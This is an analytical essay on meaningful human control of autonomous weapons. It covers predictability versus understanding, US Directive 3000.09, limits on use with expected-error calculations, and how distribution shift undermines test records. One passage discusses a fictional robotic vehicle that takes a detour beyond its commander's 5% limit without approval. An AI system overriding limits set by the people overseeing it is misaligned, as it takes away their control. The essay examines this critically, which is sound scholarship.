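Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, argue that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast by Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) describe what the user needs to understand. Moyes points out that the three of them are talking over an online platform without knowing its internal workings, and asks for the same "functional understanding" of a weapon. Before using it, the user should be able to say which external conditions will trigger it to apply force. Few people in the UN debate want soldiers to go further and study a system's internal workings, such as attention patterns.

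For the radar-hunting munition, that means knowing which emissions set it off and whether a civilian weather radar might emit something similar. The user should also know what the munition ignores, such as people standing nearby, and where it tends to fail. The user doesn't need to read code to know these things. Moyes compares the test to European data-protection law, which lets people ask for a meaningful explanation of an automated decision about them, but the weapon's user must have the explanation in advance.

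This standard is demanding. Moyes considers a weapon that has learned from examples to recognise tanks, in a way nobody can specify. Its user can say only that it attacks things that look like tanks, which doesn't help predict whether it will attack the farmer's truck. Moyes suggests that such learning may be an unacceptable basis for a target profile, and Article 36 wants to prohibit systems that their operators cannot effectively understand. An army could still name an officer to take the blame for such a system, but Moyes objects that formal accountability would then have little to do with moral responsibility. Stop Killer Robots told the UN expert group in its *Statement on Box V* (March 2026) that users' functional understanding is a key component of meaningful human control.

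Explaining a single output is a different task. A typical tool produces a heat map that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the label. An operator who sees one map learns something about that image, but not what the software will do with the next. Researchers with time to collect many maps can learn more. Shaya cites an earlier study that used heat maps on a radar classifier with 97.6% accuracy and found that the classifier relied on the background for six of the ten vehicle types. This finding is functional knowledge that someone could pass on to a crew in one sentence.

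Shaya's own results suggest another rule, which a crew could apply knowing only an image's viewing angle. When a network has no reference images of a vehicle at a given angle, it tends to label the vehicle with high confidence as a different, known type instead of as unknown. Shaya therefore recommends passing an image to a human analyst whenever its angle is too far from those in the reference library.

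### Wood's case against relying on explanations

In *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood argues that explanations contribute much less on the battlefield than their advocates suppose. He notes that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. For example, a ship's defensive gun may respond mainly to the speed and heading of an incoming object, and its user only needs to know when it works and when it doesn't. Wood adds that an AI system's opacity can be harmless. Software that learned to dogfight may be impossible to follow, but fighter jets in close combat are unlikely to hit the wrong kind of target.

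Wood points out that if an opaque weapon chooses among less obvious targets and nobody supervises it in flight, nobody would read an explanation it produced then. An explanation before launch would have to cover every combination of angle, temperature and light in which the weapon might meet an object. That list would be too long to use, and shortening it might leave out the combination that mattered.

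A supervising operator can at least read an explanation, but has little time to do so. Wood cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of software that produced heat maps to explain two possible labels for one photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" was almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". A fuller explanation might expose such a flaw, but it could take too long to absorb in combat and require a programmer's training.

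Wood also fears that explanations could do harm. Armies might assume that anyone trained on one self-explaining system can operate another, or treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a system fit for use. He grants that explanations help engineers design systems and find out why one has misbehaved. For use in the field, he trusts extensive training and testing, and a dedicated handler who ideally trains with the machine.

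Wood uses his dog, Buddy, to illustrate what a handler knows. He can distinguish six kinds of sniffing, including one for when Buddy knows there is food nearby and one for when Buddy has found something disgusting to roll in. Wood could tell a stranger that Buddy sniffs faster when he is sure of food, but the stranger would not know how fast Buddy usually sniffs, which Wood knows from familiarity.

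Much of this is compatible with Article 36's position. Wood wants handlers who know when a system will misbehave, and Moyes wants users who can state what will trigger it. Wood's objections are strong against explanations of single outputs but much weaker against functional understanding. The two disagree mainly about systems whose triggers nobody can describe. Moyes would probably rule out such a system, while Wood would allow it if the testing had been broad enough and the handler knew it well.

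The classifier that learned to recognise trees is a hard case for Wood's view. A handler could train with it for years on the same ranges, come to trust it for good reason, and still predict its output wrongly the first time it was used on a truck among trees. It is also harder to become familiar with a machine than with a dog. A software update can change a system's behaviour overnight, and a loitering munition destroys itself on its first successful mission, so its crew can become familiar only with the type.

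Wood himself describes responsibly developed systems as "generally predictable, but capable of acting unpredictably". He assumes that developers act in good faith, look hard for failures and set the software to err towards missing targets rather than hitting the wrong ones. He also leaves aside weapons that keep learning in the field. On those assumptions, testing and experience can justify using an opaque system in conditions like those of the tests. But to judge whether a new place is similar enough, someone has to know which features of a place affect the system. Testing can supply some of that knowledge if someone suspects the right feature, as it did when Shaya blanked out the vehicles.

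### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, wrote the ten questions that the Lieber Institute published in June 2026. In one of them, he restates the case of the trees as a legal problem. A system has given acceptable answers in tests, but nobody knows how it reached them. It may have been right for the wrong reasons, and the same logic may later produce a disastrous error. Boothby asks whether the test results are still enough to justify using the system.

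He doesn't give a direct answer, but expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set thresholds for different uses. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and most uses of force might require a high score. He acknowledges that people make mistakes too, but thinks others can identify a human error and learn from it, whereas with AI this may be impossible to do in time, or at all.

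His question about discrimination is first about a process whose outcome nobody can explain, but when he applies it to proportionality, it is about a process whose outcome nobody can predict. The law treats these differently, because the ban on indiscriminate attacks doesn't mention explanations. A process whose outcome nobody can explain could therefore count as discriminating if its users had good grounds for predicting what it would strike. The dispute is about whether a test record alone can provide such grounds.

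Boothby's advice on testing implies that a system's behaviour usually can't be predicted without understanding how the system works. He says testers need a complete list of everything that could make a system perform badly, from enemy hacking to a misread task, and must test for all of it. Nobody could write even a reasonable list without knowing a fair amount about how the system works. But he does not require commanders to know this, since in his view they may assume that a weapon issued by their state is lawful within its stated limits. Article 36 would require the user to understand the system too.

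### Known rules, unforeseen results

An operator can also understand a system and still be unable to predict what it will do, particularly when several machines respond to one another. Suppose three loitering munitions patrol a straight road where four enemy radar vehicles are parked, at kilometres 0, 2, 4 and 6, the last beside a farmhouse. The munitions follow two rules that an operator could learn in a minute: they choose targets in a fixed order, and each takes the nearest vehicle that no other munition has selected.

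| Munition, in order of choosing | Target if the first is at km 0.99 | Target if the first is at km 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Vehicle at km 0 | Vehicle at km 2 |
| Second, at km 2.1 | Vehicle at km 2 | Vehicle at km 4 |
| Third, at km 3.9 | Vehicle at km 4 | Vehicle at km 6, beside the farmhouse |

If a gust of wind moves the first munition 20 metres, the third one attacks beside the farmhouse, even though the third has not moved. An investigator could explain the strike completely the next day, because nothing here is random or opaque. But to predict it, the operator would have needed to know the first munition's position almost to the metre when it selected its target. A swarm of 50, with vehicles moving and an enemy jamming some of the links, would have many more points at which a small change alters which munition attacks which target.

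The operator can still say that only these four vehicles can be hit, and a computer could simulate the flight thousands of times to estimate how often each one would be. The ICRC is reluctant to accept this kind of probability distribution for swarms. If the operator judges that a strike on any of the four would be lawful, the uncertainty about which three the swarm will choose matters much less.

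Boothby raises the related problem that when linked AI systems contribute to a combined output, each system might be explicable on its own while the whole is not. Decision-support software can also work this way, as when one model summarises reports and another ranks targets from the summaries. The munitions on the road are a clearer example of an explicable system whose outcome is hard to foresee, because everything about them can be explained.

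### Together or apart

Diplomatic papers often use "transparency" for both qualities, which hides this difference. A manufacturer could publish every rule of the swarm and still leave its users unable to predict where it would strike. Another could add heat maps to an opaque classifier and claim to have met a demand for transparency. A government that wants reliable forecasts therefore has to ask for them explicitly.

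Lists of what human control requires treat the link between prediction and understanding in different ways. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?* reproduces the 2013 list in which Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control". Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, build on a philosophical theory of responsibility and apply it to AI in general. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them US Army researchers, use a list by the scholars Boutin and Woodcock to examine how commanders exercise control today.

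| Framework | Understanding | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's list of 2013 | Part of "information": why the system suggested a target | Also part of "information": the weapon's effects |
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | At least one designer or user must have it | Not a separate requirement |
| Boutin and Woodcock's list | A requirement of its own | Not listed, though people must be able to monitor reliability |
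| *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* | Part of "awareness" | A separate element that results from awareness and limits on use |

Because understanding and prediction share a single heading, planners who know why software proposed a target may feel that they have met the requirement, even if they have not worked out what the strike will do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave out prediction more deliberately, since they hold that nobody can predict such systems precisely over time in an open world. But the swarm on the road might satisfy their condition about understanding, because its designer understands it fully.

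Scoring predictability and understanding separately reveals cases like the swarm, but it can hide how the two are connected. Shaya's network might score high for predictability on MSTAR, whose images come from a single grass field, and low for understanding. The low score means that nobody knows how far beyond that field the high score applies. An official who averaged the scores, or set a pass mark for each, would miss this. A predictability score therefore has to come with reasons for expecting it to hold elsewhere.

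*A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* comes closest to showing this connection. It divides awareness into knowledge of the system, of its surroundings and of how the two interact, and treats prediction as the result. The road example shows why knowledge of the interaction is a separate category, since knowing each munition's rules was not enough. Under the framework, commanders can also make up for poor understanding by setting tighter limits on a weapon's use.

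## The view that limits on use can stand in for predicting each act

Tighter limits might also replace much of the need to predict what a weapon will do. Several military researchers argue, and US policy largely assumes, that people can control a weapon without predicting each thing it will do, as long as they limit what it can do. Supporters of this view accept a small risk of a wrongful strike, as armies already do with soldiers and shells. The ICRC wants similar limits, but so that users can satisfy themselves beforehand that every possible strike is lawful.

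### How commanders control people

A commander who orders a company to clear a village doesn't know which doors the soldiers will go through or who will fire first. The commander gives them an objective, a boundary they may not cross, a deadline and rules about when they may shoot. Western armies call this mission command. The leader states the purpose of an operation and how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates work out how to achieve that purpose. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, trace the idea to the Prussian army of about 150 years ago.

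Madison and colleagues describe the routines US Army commanders use to make this safe enough. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent in their own words. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry it out, including routes, formations and how they will handle the risks. Staffs rehearse in simulated exercises against a live opponent who is free to surprise them, and military lawyers review the rules of engagement. Madison and colleagues consider the resulting control "acceptable, albeit not absolute", although none of these routines forecasts who will shoot whom.

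The routines sometimes fail. At Nasiriyah in Iraq in 2003, units relied on radio without meeting face to face, and an American A-10 aircraft mistakenly attacked US Marines. In 2015, US forces killed 42 people when they bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which they had mistaken for a Taliban target. People respond to such cases by asking whether the intelligence was adequate and whether everyone followed the rules, and few conclude that armies have no control over their forces. Supporters of limits can ask for machines to be judged in the same way, by whether the people who set the limits had good reason to expect an acceptable range of outcomes.

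The analogy has gaps, as its supporters know. A soldier judges the target again before firing, which a munition can't do in the legal sense. Hepworth and colleagues rate how well the principles of mission command apply to machines. They rate mutual trust as not applicable, and the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative as applicable only in some contexts. Errors also spread differently, because munitions running the same software may all make the same mistake at once, while soldiers misread a scene in somewhat different ways and one may notice another's mistake.

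### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, applies this approach to weapons. First issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, its central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level varies by weapon, type of warfare and even function within a weapon. The primer adds that judgment requires involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not manual control. Another Congressional Research Service note on the policy (2026) describes a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon, which can then operate autonomously. All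 the human judgment may therefore come before launch.

The department relies heavily on testing to make that judgment an informed one. Together with training and doctrine, tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will do three things:

- function as anticipated in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures;
- complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intend, or else break off or ask the operator for more input;
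- be robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures.

The first of these requires predictability only in the weapon's general performance. Testers have to predict how well a munition tells radar vehicles from trucks, but not which vehicle it will hit in a particular attack. The second limits the weapon's use and sets a rule for what happens when the weapon can't stay within the limit. The third is about minimising failure, which the department defines broadly enough to include jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The department says this means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but gives no figure for what is acceptable.

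Testing must also continue after the first trials. Testers must analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour and check that safety features still work after software changes. Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that someone is monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures.

How a crew uses a munition can determine how the department classifies it. A homing munition that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. The same munition, sent to search for whatever radars it can find, would be autonomous. The seeker is equally good at recognising targets in both cases, but in the first the crew's procedures give it little opportunity to select the wrong one.

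A crew may also choose a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general type of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives an example in which this is hard to apply. A brigade sends a swarm of drones after a tank formation that aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, even if it stays inside the area its commander set. The human choice of target may no longer apply to anything the drones can find.

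Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The department exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attacks, and its deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The policy only partly substitutes limits for prediction, because the department also wants operators to understand the capabilities and limitations of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions, and calls for technologies that are explainable to relevant personnel.

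On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The department appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the public policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate panel's draft defence act that would write the rule on human judgment and the review process into law, require ways for people to intervene, and set up a database of failures and near misses. A House committee's version would only instruct the Pentagon to update its directive. In the summer, the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether the Senate rules would pass Congress.

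A policy of this kind depends on people doing the testing and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 10 officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI. The sample is small, not all of the projects are weapons, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon also proposed cutting the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, and the Senate committee wants that office to make sure autonomous weapons function as anticipated.

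### Orders for situations nobody is watching

Some scholars want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) starts from the limits of human supervision. Machines may be too numerous or too fast for anyone to follow. They may also do so little, as on a long undersea patrol, that the person watching loses concentration.

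Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive in which patients record what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. People with the authority to use a weapon would set out what it may do in future situations, while they have time to think and consult experts. They would prepare by working with the system in trials and simulations run at a speed people can follow. Engineers would slow down a cyber defence so that its users could examine each decision, and speed up an undersea patrol so that they could see months of behaviour in one sitting. If something went wrong, investigators could compare the system's actions with what the directive allowed.

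A patient's directive may not cover the illness the patient develops, but doctors can then ask the family what the patient would have wanted. A weapon in a situation its directive doesn't cover needs a default, and the people who wrote the directive need to know what will result from it. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns.

Hepworth and colleagues rely even less on prediction. They object to "control" because they take it to mean direct oversight by someone who can intervene. Such oversight fails when the enemy jams the communications link, and it gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Their approach "does not attempt to predict the actions of the machine agent", a task that may be impossible in some circumstances. Designers would instead give the machine constraints and preferences that match the legal, ethical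 and military considerations a commander works with.

In their fictional example, an unarmed robotic vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle's software offers the commander three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, the slowest is steep and well hidden, and the commander chooses the third, a partly covered track. The orders are to put concealment before speed, report if the risk of detection rises above normal limits, and notify the commander, with a recommendation, of any deviation that adds more than 5% to the journey time.

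At first the arrangement works as intended. The track is dusty, so the vehicle slows down to avoid being seen, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour at once. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

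Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as the kind of initiative a good human subordinate would show, but it also meant that the limit no longer constrained the software. The soldier was protected because the software weighed survival, concealment and delay roughly as the commander would have. The commander was therefore relying on a prediction of how the software would interpret an order when it could no longer request clarification. The extra two percentage points did no harm in an ambulance, but a loitering munition with the same latitude might follow a radar vehicle out of the area that the munition's crew had checked for civilians.

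Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, but it sets the opposite default for weapons. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits must end the engagement or get more input. A limit can replace a prediction only if it is that firm. Hepworth and colleagues do accept that a machine must behave predictably in its context, and they want commanders to train with it until they know its limitations.

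### Calculating a bound

Limits on area, time, targets and the number of attacks can be put into figures. Suppose a crew releases eight camera-equipped loitering munitions to search 12 square kilometres of countryside for radar vehicles. There is on average one civilian truck for every two square kilometres that the software could mistake for a radar vehicle, and tests suggest that the munitions will attack 2% of such trucks. Then

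expected wrongful engagements = look-alikes per km² × area searched × chance of engaging each

= 0.5 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.12

The crew should expect about 12 wrongful strikes in every 100 missions like this one. It can't predict which truck will be hit, or on which mission, but it can weigh this rate against the value of destroying the radars. The table shows how the crew can also lower the rate without changing the software, first in the ordinary countryside and then in the same countryside with ten times as many look-alikes.

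| Plan | Expected wrongful strikes, 0.5 look-alikes per km² | Expected wrongful strikes, 5 per km² | Most strikes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight munitions, 12 km² | 0.12 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Eight munitions, 6 km² | 0.06 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Eight munitions, half the flight time, so half the ground covered | 0.06 | 0.6 | 8 |
| One munition, 12 km² | 0.11 | 0.70 | 1 |

Halving the area halves the expected number of mistakes, since the munitions pass half as many trucks. Shortening the flight has the same effect if the munitions would have spent the extra time over new ground. If they would have circled over the same trucks instead, making three passes over each with an independent 2% chance of a mistake on each pass, the expected number is about 0.35, and cutting the flight to one pass brings it back to 0.12. But if the software classifies a truck the same way every time, the extra passes add no mistakes,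 so cutting them doesn't lower the number.

The last row shows a cap of one engagement, because a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes. The chance that it hits one of six trucks is 1 − 0.98⁶, or 0.11. A real radar in the area would lower this chance, because the munition might find the radar first. The cap seems to make almost no difference, since two wrongful strikes on one mission were already unlikely.

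That is true only if the mistakes are independent. Suppose all six trucks are the same model, and that in a certain evening light, which occurs on 2% of missions, the software mistakes every one of them for a radar vehicle. The expected number of wrongful strikes for eight munitions is still 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, but now one mission in 50 ends with six wrongful strikes and the other 49 with none. Sending a single munition would cut the expected number to 0.02. A cap is therefore most valuable against shared errors, which make software unlike a company of soldiers and which an average alone does not reveal.

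A limit on targets lowers the last factor in the formula, the chance that the munition attacks each truck. If the munition also has to detect a radar emission before it dives, it will hardly ever attack an ordinary truck. If the chance per truck is 0.1% instead of 2%, the expected number of such attacks falls to 0.006. But the munition then won't attack any radar whose crew has switched it off. The other limits have drawbacks too. A smaller area may not contain the radars, and one munition can destroy only one of them.

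### If refugees take the same road

Suppose that fighting nearby drives people from their homes, and their vehicles raise the density of look-alikes tenfold, to five per square kilometre. With the same munitions and limits, the expected number of wrongful strikes rises from 0.12 to 1.2. To get back to 0.12, the crew would have to shrink the area to 1.2 square kilometres. The crew would do so only if it knew about the refugees, so the bound depends on a forecast of the surroundings.

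Supporters of limits can reasonably reply that estimating how many civilians are on a road is ordinary military intelligence and doesn't require predicting what the machine will do. Staffs had to make such estimates long before munitions contained software, and an artillery commander who failed to notice the refugees would also kill people. Reconnaissance flights and reports from aid agencies can reveal a column of refugees, and a cautious staff can plan for the highest civilian density it considers plausible.

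The reply is wrong about the third factor in the formula, because the 2% is a forecast of the machine's behavior, although of a rate and not a particular act. The reply is mostly right about the first factor, but that also depends partly on the machine. An intelligence officer can count trucks, but a look-alike is whatever the software might confuse with a radar vehicle, so the officer needs someone who knows the software to say what to count. Refugees pile mattresses and furniture on the roofs of their trucks, and from above a loaded truck might look more like a radar vehicle than an empty one does. If the munitions attacked 6% of loaded trucks, the expected number would be 5 × 12 × 0.06 = 3.6. Even an accurate count of the trucks would not have revealed the higher rate.

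Some of the limits hold however many trucks there are. One munition can strike only once, and if its navigation and timer work, it will strike inside the search area before a set time. These are still predictions about a machine, and jamming can disrupt navigation, but they are much easier to test than a prediction of how a classifier will label a loaded truck. The case for limits is strongest here, because they replace a hard prediction with several easier ones. Whether the easier ones are enough depends on the worst strike the limits still allow. Over a sea that holds only enemy warships, the crew needs to know little more than that the munition will stay there. On the refugees' road, the worst strike is a direct hit on a truck full of people, and even a single munition's chance of hitting one of the refugees' trucks could be as high as 70%.

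## How surroundings change behaviour, and how far tests can forecast it

The crew on the refugees' road took its 2% error rate from tests, and that figure could be badly wrong if nobody had tested loaded trucks. Engineers call it a distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing. Wood's case for using opaque systems and the formula for limits on use both depend on test results holding in places where nobody has tested.

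### From fog to a missed vehicle

Engineers train a network to recognise radar vehicles by showing it thousands of labelled images and adjusting millions of internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The network then converts the brightness of the pixels into a score for "radar vehicle", and the munition attacks if the score passes a threshold. The pixels also depend on the light, the camera, the air between the camera and the vehicle, and the ground behind it, and training fits the internal numbers to the mixture of these in the training images.

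Fog is the easiest case to follow. It blocks part of the light from the scene and adds grey light of its own:

brightness in the image = *t* × true brightness + (1 − *t*) × brightness of the fog

Here *t* is the share of light that gets through, which falls exponentially with distance and fog density. Suppose the vehicle has a brightness of 0.7, the ground 0.3 and the fog 0.5. In clear air, the vehicle and the ground differ by 0.4. If only a quarter of the light gets through, the vehicle's apparent brightness is 0.55 and the ground's is 0.45, a difference of 0.1. The edges and shapes that the network uses fade, the score drops below the threshold, and the munition flies past a vehicle it would have attacked on a clear day. If many vehicles score just above the threshold, slightly thicker fog can push a large share of them below it, so the error rate may not rise in proportion to fog density.

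Infrared cameras record heat, so their images change with the time of day and the season, even in clear air. When a vehicle and the ground reach the same temperature, the vehicle almost disappears from the image. Trees and buildings hide parts of a vehicle, and in a radar image the echo from a nearby tree can overlap with the vehicle's own. Clutter also causes false alarms, because each extra shed or tractor might score above the threshold.

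Unlike the weather, an enemy can look for a system's weak points. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* describes an early example. A team from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent six days with a group of Marines improving a robot's ability to detect people. The Marines then put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight of them tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked along holding branches from a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, because it had learned to recognise people who were walking. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, the Marines needed only a day to work out how to beat it.

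A current detector might well notice a somersaulting Marine, but the six days of training did not reveal the weakness because nobody tried to find one until the game. An average error rate is too optimistic against an opponent who is looking for weaknesses, because that opponent will choose the conditions in which the error rate is worst. Enemies can also attack the data directly, for example by jamming. ArcticToday's *Jammed and confused* reports that a drone under jamming repeatedly failed to find its target in a 2025 trial in Alaska.

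### How much accuracy a new setting costs

Researchers have measured several of these effects separately. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added artificial fog at ten densities to videos of drones, so that only the visibility changed. A detector trained on clear images found 91.9% of the drones in clear air but only 38.2% in the third-lightest fog. Its overall score, which reflects missed drones, false alarms and how accurately it outlines each drone, fell from 0.567 in clear air to 0.022 in the thickest fog. The lightest fog caused about a third of that loss.

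Testing a drone detector only in clear air and the thickest fog can give a wrong forecast for the conditions in between. At half the maximum density, a straight line between the two results predicts a score of 0.29, but the detector scored 0.19. For a second detector, which the researchers trained on a mixture of clear and foggy images, the same method predicts 0.30, but the detector scored 0.46 on the same videos. The researchers had also expected small drones to become harder to find faster than large ones, but their results did not support this. The fog was artificial and densest in the middle of the picture, where most of the drones were, but a check with evenly spread fog produced the same early drop in the first detector's score.

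Changes of place and camera are harder to rank by severity. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained detectors on some collections of infrared video and tested them on others. One detector scored 0.747 on new recordings from its own collection, 0.732 on a second collection, and only 0.010 on a third. A buyer could not have predicted from the first score which of the other two results to expect. An engineer who looked at the third collection might have expected the failure, because it used false colours and its drones were filmed from another drone, but Lenhard and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

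Another comparison used two cameras that had filmed the same flights at the same sites from different viewpoints. A detector trained on the first camera's images scored 0.614 on the second's, close to the 0.625 scored by a detector trained on the second's. But the detector trained on the second camera's images scored only 0.459 on the first's, compared with 0.690 for the detector trained on the first's. Results also varied with the surroundings. The detector trained on the largest collection missed 22% of drones in recordings with a sky background and 68% in urban ones. It missed 38% when drones stood out by their heat and 65% when they were about the same temperature as their surroundings. Scenes with buildings made up 43% of its training images, yet it missed 64% of the drones in such scenes, so having many examples of a setting does not guarantee good results there.

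Radar avoids many problems of light and weather, but it has others. Shaya's tests on new terrain used a collection of 194,324 images. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the collection and used it to compare ten recognition networks. The table gives the best score any of the ten achieved after each change.

| Change between training and testing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 96.4% |
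| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Radar looks down at 30° instead of 15° | 63.2% |
| Radar looks down at 60° instead of 15° | 21.3% |
| City, factory and woodland instead of sand and bare soil | 33.6% |
| Vehicles seen from directions not in the training images | 29.0% |

The network in the first row also had more training images than the others, but that can't explain most of the differences, since the network in the second row had less than half as many and still reached 89.2%. A tester would have concluded that the networks cope well with change if the only change tried was a new frequency band, but badly if it was a new viewing angle.

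The ranking of the networks changed too. The network that scored highest in matched conditions, with 96.4%, scored 19.5% in the new scenes and 2.7% in woodland. An army that chose it for its score in matched conditions would have bought the second-worst of the ten for woodland. The best network in the new scenes had scored 89.1% in matched conditions, where it ranked fourth at best. The ranking of sensors can also change. *AVID* (2026) estimated how often software might confuse birds with drones. In clean images, the estimate was slightly lower for visible light than for infrared (0.148 against 0.162). Severe speckle noise, a grainy disturbance, raised it to 0.375 for visible light but only 0.222 for infrared. Under one kind of blurring, visible light still had the lower estimate.

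### What a clean test record supports

Suppose a munition completes 300 independent trials without attacking a single wrong object. If its true failure rate per trial is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

A munition that fails 1% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. A clean run of 300 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. Even after such a run, an army that launched 1,000 of these munitions could expect as many as ten wrongful attacks. The upper limit after *n* clean trials is roughly 3/*n*, so it takes about 3,000 clean trials to show a rate below 0.1%.

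The trials also have to be independent, and video images seldom are. The largest test set that Lenhard and colleagues used contains 70,214 images from 60 recordings, and consecutive images, a 25th of a second apart, show almost the same scene. If a detector made no mistakes on any of them, counting every image as a trial would give an upper limit of 0.004% on its error rate. Counting each recording as one trial would give a limit of 4.9%.

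Even a correct limit on the failure rate applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Three hundred flights over a dry range in June give no limit for January. To apply the June results to January, testers need a reason to think that the season makes no difference, or an estimate of how much difference it makes.

The simplest estimate takes account of how often each condition occurs. Suppose a system errs 1% of the time in clear air and 20% of the time in fog. If a tenth of the test takes place in fog and six-tenths of the mission does, the overall rates are

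test: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

mission: 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 20% = 12.4%

The error rate has more than quadrupled, from 2.9% to 12.4%, although the software performs as it did before in each kind of weather. This kind of shift is the easiest to manage. Staff can calculate the new rate before launch if they have a weather forecast and the error rate for each kind of weather, but not if they have only the overall figure of 2.9%.

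The calculation is less precise than it looks, because little of the testing took place in fog. If there were 300 trials, only 30 were in fog, and six of those went wrong. The true error rate in fog could plausibly be anywhere between 8% and 39%, which puts the mission's error rate between 5% and 24%. Testers who know where a system will be used can narrow this range by running more trials in fog.

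The word "fog" also covers many conditions. The detector that Levy Birkental and colleagues trained on clear images missed 8% of drones in clear air and 62% in the third-lightest fog. If the mission's fog is thicker than the test's and the error rate in it is 60%, the overall error rate is 36.4%, which could not have been predicted from the expected hours of fog alone.

### Too many combinations to try

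Fog also combines with other factors. Suppose eight factors affect how software classifies a truck: its type, its load, the viewing angle, the terrain, the weather, the time of day, the season and what its driver has done to hide it. If each factor has only four levels, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take almost 20 million trials.

Software testers often reduce such numbers with a covering array, a small set of trials in which every level of each factor occurs at least once with every level of each other factor. The eight factors form 28 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 448. Each trial covers 28 of these combinations, and about two dozen well-chosen trials can cover them all.

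Those trials would include every pairing of snow, woodland and a loaded truck, but perhaps never all three together. There are 3,584 combinations of three factors, and 24 trials can cover at most 1,344 of them, or 38%. The trials also cover each pair only once or twice on average. If the software misclassifies one in five loaded trucks at dusk, a single trial will probably not reveal the problem. Covering arrays work best for ordinary programs, in which a faulty combination usually fails every time. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys versions made for learned systems, including one that generates inputs to activate many combinations of the network's internal units. But activating more units does not show that the tests cover more battlefield conditions.

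The US Department of Defense warns in its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) that covering arrays and other standard test designs may not capture how widely a learned system's behaviour varies. Some of these designs assume that performance changes smoothly between tested points, so the department says they tend to overestimate how predictable such systems are. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it recommends that testers search for failures, using the result of each trial to choose the next, much as the Marines did.

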